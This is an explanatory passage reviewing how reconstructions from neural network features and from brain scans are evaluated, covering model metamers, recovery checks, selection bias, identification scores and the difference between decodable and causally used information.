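Whether a feature distance is large depends on how spread out the features of different images are. Mahendran and Vedaldi point out that a distance of 0.1 may be very large for one representation and 100,000 very small for another. In 2014 they therefore divided the distance by the average feature distance between pairs of their 100 test photographs. In 2016 they gave a formula that instead divides the squared distance by the squared length of the target features. An error of 20% under the 2016 formula means that the distance is 45% of that length, so percentages from the two works are not directly comparable.

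The average distance between photographs is a lenient reference. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so in a random sample of 100 photographs only about 5 of the 4,950 pairs share a class. A classifier's deep layers tend to bring photographs of the same class together, so another photograph of the same kind of bird may be much closer than the average. A reconstruction with an error of 25% of the average distance would be a good match if two flamingo photographs were typically 90% of that distance apart, but if they were typically 30% apart, it would be hardly closer to the original than a different flamingo. There is little point in asking for a closer match than the distance the features move after a change nobody would notice, such as saving the photograph as a high-quality JPEG.

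Feather and colleagues used a stricter reference. They measured the match between the features of a million randomly chosen pairs of training images, and accepted a reconstruction only if its match fell outside that distribution. About a thousand of those pairs would share a class, if the classes were equally common. Reconstructions had to pass on three measures: two kinds of correlation, and the signal-to-noise ratio

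SNR = 10 log₁₀( Σx² / Σ(x − y)² ),

where x stands for the target features and y for those of the reconstruction. At 20 decibels, the squared distance is 1% of the squared length of the target. Correlation alone would miss errors of scale. If the target is (1,2,3) and the reconstruction has the features (2,4,6), the correlation is perfect, but the SNR is 0 decibels because the error is as long as the target itself.

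A single error value for a whole layer can also hide a local error. Suppose a feature map has 7 by 7 positions, and all of them contribute equally to the distance between photographs. If a reconstruction matches the target exactly at 48 positions and differs from it as much as a random photograph would at the last one, its error is √(1/49), or 14%, of the average distance. That is within the range that Mahendran and Vedaldi reported for most AlexNet layers, yet a whole object could be wrong. Comparing the features position by position would reveal the error.

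### Feature space or image space

Mahendran and Vedaldi judge reconstructions by their features because they want to study invariance. A pixel score would penalize any difference from the original, even one that doesn't affect the features. For example, several reconstructions they made of an abstract picture from deep layers of VGG-VD had much the same texture, but the corners, edges and colours of the patches differed. These differences would score badly in pixels, but they are evidence that the deep layers respond to the texture and are largely insensitive to its exact arrangement.

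A low re-encoding error does not show that an inversion is correct when the question is how much detail a layer retains. If an encoder gave every image the same code, any reconstruction would have a re-encoding error of zero, even a blank one. The more a layer discards, the easier it is to reach a low error. To find out whether a layer keeps the colour of a bird, a researcher has to compare the reconstructed bird with the one in the original photograph. Image error over many new photographs also gives an upper bound on the representation loss, which re-encoding error cannot do.

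Image error and re-encoding error are most useful together. If both are high, the inverter has failed to find an image that matches the features, even though the original matches them exactly. If the image error is high but the re-encoding error is low, the encoder gives nearly the same features to two different images. The small remaining difference between the features may still hold the missing detail, as it does in an ill-conditioned encoder.

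### What the test catches

Re-encoding exposes invented content that contradicts the features, but not invented content that the features do not determine. The test is also less independent for some inverters than for others. A decoder trained on pixel error is not trained to reduce the re-encoding error, so a low re-encoding error is evidence that it has used the features well. A pixel search minimises the re-encoding error directly, so a high error shows that the search got stuck and a low one shows that it converged, possibly on patterns that mean nothing to a person.

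### Showing the images to people

Feather and colleagues measured how often this happens. They call an image that matches a photograph's features at some layer a *model metamer*, after the term in vision science for physically different stimuli that look identical. They chose 400 ImageNet photographs, 25 from each of 16 everyday categories such as bear, boat and clock. For each photograph and layer, they started from noise and adjusted the pixels for 24,000 steps, with no smoothness penalty or other prior. A metamer had to pass the three tests of feature match, and the network had to assign it the same category as its photograph.

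The participants saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern for another 300, and then clicked on one of 16 icons, so guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. In laboratory pilots of the same task, people had named 89% of ordinary photographs correctly. The first experiment had 22 participants and used metamers from five standard classifiers. A second had 21 participants and used metamers from five networks trained on larger datasets.

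People recognised metamers from the early layers, which looked much like the originals. Their accuracy fell with depth and was near chance at the last layers of all ten networks, where many of the metamers looked like noise. The networks classified these metamers as accurately as the photographs. Poor convergence does not explain the result, since the feature correlations were generally close to 1 and how closely a metamer matched did not predict whether people could recognise it. Results were similar for networks trained without labels and for networks trained to rely less on texture.

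A reconstruction can therefore have a low re-encoding error and still show nothing recognisable. The layer fails to distinguish these images from a photograph, as with the noise patterns from CLIP, but this does not show that it has lost the photograph's content.

#### Adding a prior

Feather and colleagues left out priors on purpose, because a prior can hide how much a network's invariances differ from a person's. But they also tested the smoothness penalty of Mahendran and Vedaldi on AlexNet, again with a larger weight at deeper layers. With the penalty, people recognised more of the metamers, though still far fewer of them than of the photographs. The features also tended to match less well, and with the strongest penalty only 2 of 400 images passed the matching criteria at the first rectified layer. A researcher who reports only the clearer pictures may therefore be showing worse solutions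 to the original problem of matching the features.

Changing the encoder helped more. Adversarial training, in which a network learns to classify images correctly despite small changes designed to fool it, made late-layer metamers much easier for people to recognise. Training with random changes of the same size did not have this effect. People still recognised late-layer metamers from adversarially trained networks less reliably than natural images.

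#### Showing the images to other networks

Feather and colleagues also tested each network's metamers on the other networks, which generally could not recognise late-layer metamers from a standard ResNet-50. Across 219 layers of the networks, the share of metamers that other networks recognised was strongly correlated with the share that people recognised. The unrecognisable images therefore seem to come largely from quirks of a single network rather than from invariances that any image classifier needs. This suggests an easy way to screen reconstructions, because if a second encoder cannot recognise one, a person probably can't either.

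In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) adjusted an image to match the features of ConvNeXt, AlexNet and two ResNets, switching network every ten steps. The results were recognisable even at 80% of the networks' depth. Lukas and colleagues report that about 25 networks not used to make the images classified them with an average accuracy of 42% at this depth, compared with less than 20% in most of their previous experiments. Groups of standard vision transformers did worse. Adversarially trained transformers produced natural-looking images that other networks often failed to recognise.

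These clearer images are less useful for studying one layer, because each extra network supplies its own features of the original photograph, and those features may contain details that the layer under study has lost. An image that matches the features from four encoders shows what the four sets of features determine jointly.

Researchers have since extended the method. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) applies it to networks that process graphs, and *MAME* uses feedback from human viewers to explore metamers.

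### The search decides which matching image appears

Metamer experiments test only the images that a particular search finds. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not sample a network's metamers evenly. Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, show how much the choice of search can matter. They compared different choices of a term R, which their pixel search adds to the normalised feature distance. With R set to zero, they showed people each result next to the original and the noise the search started from, and asked which of the two it resembled more. In a second task, people matched each result to one of three photographs, so guessing would be right 33% of the time. The table gives the results for ImageNet networks.

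| Network | Training | Closer to the original | Matched to the right photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Standard | 0% | 33% |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 93% | 96% |
| ResNet-50 | Standard | 5% | 38% |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 99.5% | 99% |
| VGG16 | Standard | 0% | 34% |
| VGG16 | Adversarial | 95.5% | 92% |

The adversarially trained networks do much better here than in the experiments of Feather and colleagues. The tasks may explain much of the difference, because a smudge with the right colours looks more like a photograph than like noise, even though a person may be unable to name the object in it.

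Nanda and colleagues then changed R. Adding a smoothness term made the standard ResNet-50's images show some of the original's colour patterns. When they instead added a term that rewards a high LPIPS distance from the original, even the adversarially trained ResNet-50 produced images that looked nothing like the photograph. So the 99.5% describes the images that an unguided search tends to reach, and there are other images with similar features that people would judge very differently. The extra term competes with the feature match, so such images count as evidence only if their re-encoding error stays low. Nanda and colleagues recommend setting R to zero when comparing networks, which makes the comparison fairer but doesn't reveal what all the matching images have in common.

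### Accurate pictures from inaccurate features

The opposite mismatch occurs when the target features are wrong but the picture is right. *Readout Representation* tested this with 64 ImageNet photographs. It computed the features of each one, added random noise and inverted the result, in most cases with the deep image prior. It measured both the damage to the features and the error in the picture by correlation distance (one minus the correlation). To move the features by a distance c, the noise needs the variance

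σ² ≈ Var(h) · (1/(1 − c)² − 1),

where Var(h) is the variance of the original feature values. At a distance of 0.7, the noise has about ten times the variance of the features. Yet in the lower and some of the middle layers of VGG19, the reconstructed pixels were still within 0.1 of the original. DINOv2's lower to middle layers and CLIP's lower layers behaved similarly.

*Readout Representation* defines *representation size* as the largest distance at which an image stays within 0.1 of the original. The table gives averages for five VGG19 layers. The last column, calculated from the formula, compares the noise at that distance with the features.

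| Inverted values | Representation size | Noise variance ÷ feature variance |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels, no encoder | 0.32 | 1.2 |
| conv1_1 | 0.81 | 27 |
| conv2_1 | 0.78 | 20 |
| conv3_1 | 0.73 | 13 |
| conv4_1 | 0.40 | 1.8 |
| conv5_1 | 0.11 | 0.3 |

The first row gives the noise tolerance of the deep image prior alone. The first three layers tolerate far more noise, so the prior cannot fully explain their tolerance. The main findings also held when plain pixel optimisation replaced the prior.

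Redundancy explains the rest. Suppose an encoder copies a pixel value 100 times, and each copy gets independent noise with ten times the pixel's variance. The search finds the value that best fits all the copies, which is their average. Averaging reduces the noise variance to a tenth of the pixel's, so the recovered value has a 0.95 correlation with the true one. *Readout Representation* shows the same effect with 100 simulated neurons that respond to overlapping ranges of a single number.

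A faithful picture is therefore not evidence that the features were accurate. A method that predicts features badly may still lead to a good reconstruction, because the inverter corrects the errors. In the example with 100 copies, the reconstruction is nearly perfect but has a high re-encoding error, because no image has features close to the noisy target. A high re-encoding error can thus mean either that the inverter failed or that no image could have produced the target features. If the true features are available, comparing the reconstruction's features with them distinguishes these cases.

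Random noise is also an easy kind of error to remove. But if every copy of the pixel were too high by the same amount, the average would be too high by that amount, and the search would return the wrong brightness with a perfect feature match. Errors that move the features towards those of another photograph are of this second kind. The representation sizes don't show how well an image could be recovered despite such errors.

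#### What the sizes measure

*Readout Representation* found larger sizes for photographs that VGG19 classified correctly than for those it misclassified, especially in later layers. The paper suggests that the size could help assess how reliably a network perceives a given image, but the result is preliminary because each group had only eight photographs.

Images of pure noise had a size of zero in every layer, and the inverter is a likely cause. VGG19's first layer has 64 channels at full resolution, or about 21 output values for every pixel value, so it is unlikely to discard most of a noise image. But the deep image prior resists producing noise. If it fails to return the image even from undisturbed features, the size is zero regardless of what the layer contains.

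The threshold of 0.1 also allows some loss. Correlation ignores overall brightness and contrast, and in most photographs broad shapes account for more of the variance than fine texture, so a slightly blurred copy can pass. SSIM, LPIPS and two other image measures showed the same general trends.

### A representation defined by what can be recovered

Based on these experiments, *Readout Representation* proposes that features represent whatever a chosen readout procedure recovers from them, regardless of what caused them. The usual view is that features represent the image that caused them. Under the proposal, an image's representation is the whole region of feature space from which the procedure returns that image.

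The proposal is meant to handle cases where brain activity represents something other than what caused it. If someone mistakes a rope for a snake, the rope caused the activity, but the person reports seeing a snake. Under the proposed definition, the activity represents a snake and misrepresents the rope. Dreams aren't caused by an outside image, so a definition based on causes is of little use for them.

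But this definition makes a layer's content depend on the inverter. When the deep image prior returned a flat colour from CLIP's features, those features would, by definition, have represented a flat colour. With a better inverter, the same features would represent a photograph. *Readout Representation* excludes the most trivial procedures by requiring that the encoder and the readout together distinguish at least two inputs correctly, but this condition is weak. For the encoder that adds two pixels, an inverter that returns (5,5) for the code 10 and (3,1) for every other code qualifies, because it gets two images right. The code 7 then represents (3,1), even though those pixels add up to 4.

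The experiments don't require the new definition either. Someone who holds the usual view can describe the same result as VGG19's early layers encoding images redundantly and an inverter being able to remove a lot of random noise. The results also don't give much support to the claim that abstraction and fine detail coexist, at least in VGG19's deepest layers. At conv5_1 the average size is only 0.11, with a spread of 0.17 between images, so for many photographs a little noise, or none, was probably enough to push the reconstruction past the threshold.

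The definition also leaves out the later layers of the network. An inverter may recover a dog from heavily perturbed features that VGG19's later layers would classify as something else. Feeding the perturbed features through those layers would show whether the network still classifies them as a dog.

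## What do tests on reconstructions from brain activity show about inverters?

An inverter can return a good picture from inaccurate features. Researchers who reconstruct pictures from brain scans depend on this, because their features are always estimates. Many of them also use diffusion decoders, which can produce a realistic photograph from almost any input, so they have developed tests to distinguish recovered content from content the inverter adds. Most of these tests also work for network features.

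### From a scan to a picture

In a typical experiment, a person looks at photographs while an fMRI scanner measures activity in thousands of small cubes of brain tissue, called voxels. A model called the *translator* learns to predict a deep network's features for each photograph from the voxel activity. An inverter then turns the predicted features into a picture. Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024) describe most methods this way in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, but call the inverter a "generator".

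A reconstruction may show a sheep instead of a dog because the translator predicted the wrong features from brain activity, or because the inverter produced the wrong image from the right features. To find out which, a researcher can run the original photograph through the network and give its true features to the inverter, a test called the *recovery check*. Any error that remains does not come from the brain data.

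Shirakawa and colleagues tested three methods. Two of them, Brain-Diffuser (2023) and a method by Takagi and Nishimoto (2023), are text-guided. Both predict an image autoencoder's features for the photograph and CLIP's features for captions that people wrote about it, and a diffusion model then generates the image. Brain-Diffuser also predicts CLIP's features for the photograph itself. The third method, iCNN (2019), predicts VGG19 features and searches for an image that matches them, using a pretrained image generator as the prior.

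### What the recovery check found

When given true features, iCNN produced pictures that closely resembled the originals, while the text-guided methods produced scenes that had a similar meaning but looked different. Shirakawa and colleagues show this with example images and give no scores.

Brain-Diffuser works in two stages. The first decodes the autoencoder's features into an initial image, which was very similar to the original when the true features were used. In the second, the diffusion model redraws this image, guided by the CLIP features, and the result was much less faithful. The second stage therefore lost information that the initial image contained, which makes this an inverter error.

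Caption features omit details that no inverter could recover from the caption alone. For example, "a man riding a wave" doesn't specify the colour of the surfboard. The recovery check measures only the total error, so a researcher needs other evidence to tell how much of it comes from the features and how much from the inverter.

Passing the check is not conclusive either, because an inverter can pass by guessing from its prior, like the toy inverter that always returns the more common image. This also applies to the suggestion in *Overcoming Output Dimension Collapse* (2025) that the check can ensure that a reconstruction contains only information from the features. A pass is stronger evidence when the image is unlikely under the prior.

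Shirakawa and colleagues also ran the check on single layers of VGG19, using three sample images. Pixel optimisation gave reasonable pictures up to about the 11th of the 19 layers, the deep image prior up to the 13th, and a generator trained on photographs up to the 15th. They conclude that much of the image survives through most of the network. The result for the 13th layer is good evidence for this, because the deep image prior has learned nothing from photographs. At the 15th layer, the trained generator may have supplied some of the detail. A researcher who used only pixel optimisation would have placed the loss of the image at least two layers too early.

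### Test pictures that resemble the training pictures

The original results for both text-guided methods came from the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), which contains scans of eight people looking at COCO photographs. Shirakawa and colleagues repeated the tests on Deeprecon, a smaller dataset whose test photographs come from categories absent from the training set. It also has test images of simple geometric shapes.

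On NSD, Brain-Diffuser captured most of the layout and meaning of the photographs. On Deeprecon, the text-guided methods still produced realistic pictures, but these resembled the originals much less. They turned even the geometric shapes into realistic scenes. The older iCNN gave faithful results on both datasets.

One likely reason is that NSD's test photographs are very similar to its training photographs. The caption features form about 40 clusters, each described by a single word such as "airplane", "giraffe" or "tennis". Training and test photographs overlap in these clusters, and many test photographs closely match a training photograph, even in layout. A translator can therefore do well by choosing the right cluster.

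To test this, Shirakawa and colleagues removed one cluster at a time from the training data and predicted the features of the photographs in that cluster. The predictions drifted towards other clusters, and the share closest to the correct cluster was often 0%. The share was much higher when the training data included the cluster and the number of training examples was the same.

A linear translator has this limitation because its prediction is always a weighted sum of the features in the training set:

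ŷ = m₁y₁ + m₂y₂ + … + m_N y_N,

where y₁ to y_N are the training features and the scan determines the weights m. Suppose the features of a photograph are two numbers, and the training set contains only (1,1) and (4,4). Every weighted sum of these has two equal numbers, so the translator can never predict (3,1). Shirakawa and colleagues call this *output dimension collapse*. In simulations with 500,000 training examples, a translator trained on few clusters never identified a new one. With enough clusters, it identified new ones as well as familiar ones. The number it needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of feature dimensions, so variety mattered more than quantity.

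The same algebra applies to a linear inverter, whose output is a weighted sum of its training photographs. *Overcoming Output Dimension Collapse* shows how to compute the lowest error such an inverter could reach, even with noise-free brain activity. The calculation uses only the training and test images, so a researcher can do it before scanning anyone.

### Keeping the best of several samples

Takagi and Nishimoto generated five pictures for each test photograph and presented the one most similar to the original. To see how much this selection contributed, Shirakawa and colleagues shuffled each voxel's values among the test photographs, so that the scans had no connection to what the person had seen. The method still produced convincing pictures when they generated five and kept the best.

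In the toy data, if (3,1) and (1,3) are equally common, a single random guess is right half the time, but the best of five guesses is right 97% of the time. Whoever selects the best guess has to know the original, so the selection adds information that the features lack. With 40 equally common categories, an inverter that ignored its input and picked a category at random would be right 2.5% of the time with one sample and 12% with the best of five, which is enough to fill a figure with good examples. The Brain-Diffuser study did not select pictures this way, and Takagi and Nishimoto described their procedure openly in their paper.

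Realistic pictures make such results more persuasive than they should be. Suppose that 10% of a method's pictures are faithful to the original, and all of these look realistic. If only 5% of the unfaithful pictures also look realistic, a realistic picture has a 69% chance of being faithful. If a diffusion model raises that 5% to 90%, the chance falls to 11%. Shirakawa and colleagues make the same argument in general terms, saying that realism used to be good evidence of faithfulness because it was hard to achieve.

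### Identification by category

Researchers often score reconstructions with *pairwise identification*. They compare each reconstruction with the original and with one other test image, and count how often the original is more similar, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

A method can score far above 50% if it knows only the category. Suppose there are k equally common categories. The other image belongs to the same category with probability 1/k, in which case the method has to guess. If it belongs to another category, the method chooses correctly with probability q. The expected score is

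accuracy = 0.5/k + (1 − 1/k)q.

With q = 1, this gives 75% for two categories, 95% for ten and almost 99% for 40. *Brain-IT* (Beliy, Zalcher and colleagues, 2025) lists scores between 82% and 97.5% for nine earlier methods on an identification test that uses CLIP features. Identifying which of 40 categories a photograph belonged to could be enough to reach any of these scores.

The experiment with the missing clusters confirms that the measure is lenient. Although the translator often failed to place a single photograph in the right cluster, its pairwise score was often above chance. In a harder test on the full dataset, Shirakawa and colleagues checked whether the predicted features were closer to the test photograph's true features than to those of any of the 8,859 training photographs. The success rate was almost zero with CLIP features and moderate with features from VGG19's intermediate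 layers.

*Phantom Evidence* (2026), which examines how generative models create false positives in science, also recommends identification among many candidates. If 100 candidates are divided equally among ten categories, a method that recovers only the category has a 10% chance of finding the original, but its pairwise score would be about 95%. The paper also warns against circular scoring. If a method builds its picture by matching CLIP features, a good identification score with CLIP features shows that the method is consistent with itself, not that the picture resembles the original.

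In *Seeing Without Seeing*, a review of attempts to reconstruct imagined pictures, Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026) propose testing the role of categories directly by running the same pipeline on a scan from another trial and measuring how much the score falls. If the score is 90% with the right scan, 88% with a scan for another picture from the same category, and 50% with a scan for an unrelated scene, then 38 of the 40 points above 50% come from the category, and only two depend on the particular picture. They note that nobody has validated this measure on independent data, and that even a clear drop within a category doesn't confirm the details in the picture.

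### A floor, a ceiling and a bottleneck

In *BrainBits*, Mayo, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured how much brain data these methods need. They inserted a linear bottleneck into Brain-Diffuser that compressed about 14,000 voxels to a short list of numbers, and the translator had to predict all the features from that list. They trained the bottleneck and the translator together, and varied the length of the list.

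They also measured two reference scores. For the *floor*, they trained and ran the pipeline on random numbers instead of brain data, so its pictures reflected only the prior. For the *ceiling*, they gave the inverter the true features, which is in effect a scored recovery check.

| Measure (higher is better) | Floor | Ceiling | Share of the full method's score with 50 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim (learned visual similarity) | 0.15 | 0.75 | 75% |
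| CLIP similarity | 0.48 | 0.88 | 95% |
| SSIM | 0.15 | 0.30 | 100% |
| Pixel correlation | 0.05 | 0.70 | 89% |

How good a score is depends on its floor and ceiling. An SSIM of 0.27 is 80% of the way from the floor to the ceiling, even though a perfect score is 1. Brain-Diffuser reaches a CLIP similarity of 0.48 without any brain data, so that score is not evidence of partial success.

If the shares in the last column are ratios of raw scores, they make the results look better than they are. For example, if the full method had a CLIP similarity of 0.70, keeping 95% of it would give 0.665, which retains only 84% of the full method's improvement over the floor.

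The 50 numbers were also partly redundant, since about 16 principal components covered 95% of their variance, compared with 2,257 for the original scans. Mayo and colleagues conclude that the methods use little of the brain signal and that the prior supplies much of the detail. The table supports this, but the number of dimensions is only a rough measure of information, since 16 numbers with ten distinguishable levels each could in principle tell apart 10¹⁶ images. The experiment also shows only how much of the signal these methods use, and a better method might extract more from the same scans.

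Comparing a decoder with a simple baseline can reveal a complete failure that might otherwise go unnoticed. *Brain-to-Image Generation* (2026) trained an adversarial decoder on EEG, which records brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. The decoder did no better than a baseline that always returned the average training image. Its outputs for eight test images were nearly identical, differing by an average of 0.0005 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the original images differed by 0.34.

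### The methods of 2026

*Brain-IT*, which Beliy and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in April 2026, addresses some of the faults of text-guided methods. They attribute these faults to diffusion priors, which can produce realistic images even with little guidance from the brain. Their own method combines two inverters:

1. A translator predicts VGG features at many positions in several layers, and the deep image prior turns them into a rough image with the right layout.
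2. A second translator predicts 256 vectors that guide a diffusion model. The diffusion model starts from a noisy copy of the rough image instead of pure noise.
3. Another diffusion model refines the result.

Beliy and colleagues report that their method scored better than earlier ones on all the standard measures. With one hour of scans from a new person, its results were comparable to those of earlier methods with 40 hours. But the comparison uses NSD, whose training and test photographs are similar, and this similarity may raise these scores too.

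The design also makes the recovery check harder to apply. The second translator first learns to predict CLIP features, but then trains jointly with the diffusion model, and its output no longer has to match CLIP's, so the photograph's true CLIP features are not the right input for testing the diffusion model. The check still works for the VGG branch, because the deep image prior can invert the photograph's true VGG features.

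Beliy told Live Science, in *This AI finds patterns in visual brain activity*, that the final "beautification" stage can still introduce details that don't necessarily come from the brain data. Comparing the pictures before and after this stage would show which details it changed.

*Brain-IT* does not reconstruct imagined pictures, and methods that attempt this have had mixed results. Zhang and colleagues compiled published scores from tests in which people chose which of two reconstructions matched a picture. The same method produced the wrong option from a different brain pattern, so both options had the same prior. For simple shapes, MindEye2 scored 75.5% when participants saw the shapes and 50.2% when they imagined them, where chance is 50%. MIRAGE fell only from 80.8% to 73.9%. A high score on seen pictures doesn't guarantee that a method will work when the brain signal changes.

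The review also checked ten studies against a list of ten reporting items. None of the studies to which the recovery check applied reported one, and none reported how similar their training and test images were. Both are easy to add afterwards because they need no new scans. One author selected the studies, and the review did not estimate how consistently different people would score them.

### A procedure for network features

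A researcher who inverts a layer of a network can adapt these tests as follows:

1. Measure a ceiling on features that are known to determine the image, such as those of an i-RevNet. For a chain of inverse modules, such as the one for DETR, give each module the true features it learned to invert. The last module then plays the part of the inverter in a brain study, and the earlier modules play the part of the translator.
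2. Measure a floor by giving the inverter the features of a different photograph and scoring the result against the first one. Repeat this with another photograph of the same class. For squared error, also score the average training image, which is a stricter baseline because a sharp picture of the wrong scene has about twice its error.
3. Leave whole categories out of the inverter's training data and test on them. Include simple shapes or other images that the prior makes unlikely.
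4. Test whether the reconstruction identifies its original among many images of the same category. Use a similarity measure that played no part in building the inverter.
5. Decide in advance how many samples to draw and how to choose between them, and pick the published examples at random.

Some selection is still legitimate at the last step. Shirahama and colleagues kept the image whose features were closest to the target features, which requires only the inverter's input. Choosing the image closest to the original photograph would not be legitimate, because it uses the photograph the inverter is meant to reconstruct.

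The ceiling means something different for network features. In a brain study, the gap between the ceiling and the actual score measures the error added by the scan and the translator. An ordinary network inverter already receives the true features, so every inversion is a recovery check and there is no such gap. Its error still combines representation loss and inverter error. A ceiling from an i-RevNet or an early layer shows that the inverter can produce accurate pictures from suitable features, but the inverter may still fail on a deeper layer where the same detail is harder to extract.

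Working with network features avoids other difficulties of brain studies. Brain scans are noisy, so researchers often average several scans of the same picture, whereas a network with fixed weights returns the same features for an image every time, apart from rounding. A researcher can also compute features for millions of photographs, recolour an object and run the image again, or run a reconstruction back through the network. Re-encoding a reconstruction with a brain would require scanning the person again while they looked at it, or using a model that predicts the scan.

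A bottleneck also measures something different in a network, because network features have no noise. In a scan, noise can hide a weak signal, so a short list of numbers may hold most of what any method could use. In a network, a direction with very little variance can still carry exact detail, as it does in the i-RevNet. If an inverter reached its usual score on network features with only 50 numbers, this would show how little the inverter used, but the layer could contain far more.

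## Does recovered content show what the network uses?

A layer can contain more information than an inverter recovers, and more than the rest of the network uses. If an inverter recovers the grass behind a bird, that is evidence that the layer's features record the grass. It doesn't show that the classifier's output depends on the grass, or that this network keeps more of the background than another network whose reconstruction is blurred.

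### Detail that the classifier ignores

Suppose a layer turns the two pixel values of an image into their sum and difference, so that (3,1) becomes (4,2) and (1,3) becomes (4,−2). An inverter can recover both images exactly. But if the classifier uses only the sum, it gives both images the same output.

Many vision transformers have unused features of this kind by design. They classify an image from the class embedding alone, so nothing in the patch vectors can reach the output after the last attention step. In *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?*, Shu (2026) edited these vectors in a ViT-B/16 for 1,024 photographs, and the output stayed exactly the same every time. Inverting these vectors might show the photograph in detail, but the classifier could not have used any of that detail from them.

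Features can also encode a detail that doesn't affect the classifier's output. In an example by Shu, one unit computes 10b + f and another computes −b + f, where b is the brightness of the background and f is the brightness of the foreground. The classifier adds one eleventh of the first to ten elevenths of the second, so the b terms cancel and the output is exactly f. An inverter could still recover b from the two units.

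### A network that counts

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared what can be recovered from a ViT-B/32 trained to count black squares and rectangles with what the network uses. They measured recoverability with *linear probes*, simple classifiers that predict the count from a single vector. They tested what the network uses with *activation patching*, which meant copying a vector from one image's run into another's and checking whether the network's final answer changed.

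In the final layers, probes could read the total count from one object's vector with more than 90% accuracy, but copying that vector into another image didn't change the network's answer. The probes did much worse in the middle layers, yet when Huang and Chang copied an object's middle-layer vector from an image with two objects onto the same object in an image with one, the answer changed from 1 to 2. So a probe's accuracy doesn't reliably show whether the network uses the information.

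A network may use a vector even when patching it changes nothing. Probes could decode the count from the class embedding by the middle layers, but replacing the embedding there did not change the answer. Huang and Chang suggest that later attention steps were still adding new information to it.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes leftover information from earlier processing as a known problem with probes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found a similar problem in language models. The study changed groups of features that a probe for truthful and deceptive answers relied on, with random groups as controls. The results suggest that many of these features help to predict the model's behaviour but don't cause it.

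### Ranking encoders by their reconstructions

*Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* treats reconstruction quality as a direct measure of how much information an encoder keeps. For each encoder, it trains a reconstructor on 115,000 COCO photographs to minimise squared error. The reconstructor takes the vectors from the encoder's last layer, each scaled to length 1, and passes them through four transformer blocks and a series of upsampling layers.

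The main comparison is between SigLIP and SigLIP2, two image encoders with the same architecture. SigLIP is trained only to match images with captions, while SigLIP2 is also trained on other tasks, such as writing captions and predicting masked parts of an image. To score a reconstruction, the researchers ran it and the original image through either CLIP or SigLIP2 and took the cosine similarity of the two outputs. SigLIP2's reconstructions scored higher under both scoring models at all four image sizes, from 224 to 512 pixels.

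All the p-values were below 0.001, but the average scores appear only as bars in a chart. With 1,000 images, even a small, consistent difference produces a tiny p-value, so these tests don't show how much better SigLIP2 is. The two encoders also had different training data, with English captions for SigLIP and captions in many languages for SigLIP2.

The researchers also compared DINOv2, SAM (which learned to outline objects), five versions of CLIP, and two of InternViT. They concluded that training on image-based tasks and using larger input images both lead to better reconstructions. But these encoders output very different amounts of data. SAM's features contain about 3.1 million numbers (768 at each of 4,096 positions), while those of each CLIP version contain about 150,000.

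Such a ranking assumes that the reconstructor works equally well for every encoder. Using the same design each time doesn't ensure this. Scaling every vector to length 1 removes anything an encoder stores in the lengths, and four transformer blocks may be enough to decode one encoder's features but too few for another's. Differences in scores would then come partly from the reconstructor's errors.

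The choice of decoder can change a score considerably. *Rethinking the Reconstruction-Generation Gap in Representation Autoencoders* (2026) gave three decoders the same features from one layer of a frozen DINOv3 encoder:

| What the decoder received in training | PSNR (higher is better) | rFID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| All 23 layers combined | 14.31 | 11.21 |
| Seven layers combined | 17.50 | 6.35 |
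| Varying selections of layers | 25.13 | 0.45 |

The worst PSNR corresponds to about twelve times the squared error of the best, and the difference comes entirely from the decoders. This is an extreme case, because two of the decoders had never received a single layer's features in training.

Ordinary changes to a decoder also affect reconstruction scores. In *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, a larger decoder improved the rFID of DINOv2 from 0.58 to 0.49. SigLIP2 had an rFID of 0.53 with the larger decoder, so changing the encoder affected rFID less than changing the decoder did.

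The same work shows that features that give good reconstructions aren't necessarily useful for classification. MAE, an encoder trained to fill in masked patches, had by far the best rFID, at 0.16. But a linear classifier trained on its features was right on only 68.0% of ImageNet images, compared with 84.5% for DINOv2.

A ranking based on the last layer may also understate how much information an encoder keeps, since *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* got better reconstructions by combining the last several layers.

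In 2021, Teterwak and colleagues compared classifiers by their reconstructions. Their robust ResNet produced better pictures, which they took as a sign that its class scores encode more detail about objects and shapes. The scores may also be easier to decode. To separate these explanations, a researcher could train several reconstructors of different sizes and designs for each classifier. The ranking of classifiers would be much more credible if it stayed the same across reconstructors and if picture quality varied more between classifiers than between reconstructors.

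### Colour edits seen through a reconstructor

*Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* also uses its reconstructor to study how SigLIP2 encodes colour. The researchers swapped the red and blue channels in 1,024 photographs and recorded the feature vectors of both versions at every position. They computed the orthogonal matrix Q that best turned the vectors of the original photographs into those of the swapped versions. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths. They also required that applying Q twice change nothing, since swapping two channels twice restores the image.

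Such a matrix keeps some directions and reverses others. For a single pixel with red 3 and blue 1, swapping the two values leaves their sum at 4 and changes the difference, red minus blue, from 2 to −2. When the researchers dropped both requirements and fitted an unrestricted linear matrix, it still mostly kept or reversed directions, so the pattern doesn't come only from the requirements.

Applying Q to the features of new photographs and reconstructing the results produced pictures with red and blue swapped. These looked nearly identical to reconstructions of photographs whose red and blue values had been swapped in the pixels. The comparison is good because both pictures come from the same reconstructor.

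The result still shows only that the reconstructor responds to the edited features as it does to the real ones. The researchers trained the reconstructor on different photographs, without the edits, so it can't have learned the swap. But the reconstructor could hide errors in the edited features, as the inverter in *Readout Representation* did with noisy VGG19 features.

A researcher can check the edit more directly, without the reconstructor, by using new photographs to measure the distance from the edited features to the real features of the swapped photograph. This distance is then divided by the distance between the original and swapped features. A result of 0 would mean that Q reproduces the change exactly, and 1 would mean that it does no better than leaving the features unchanged.

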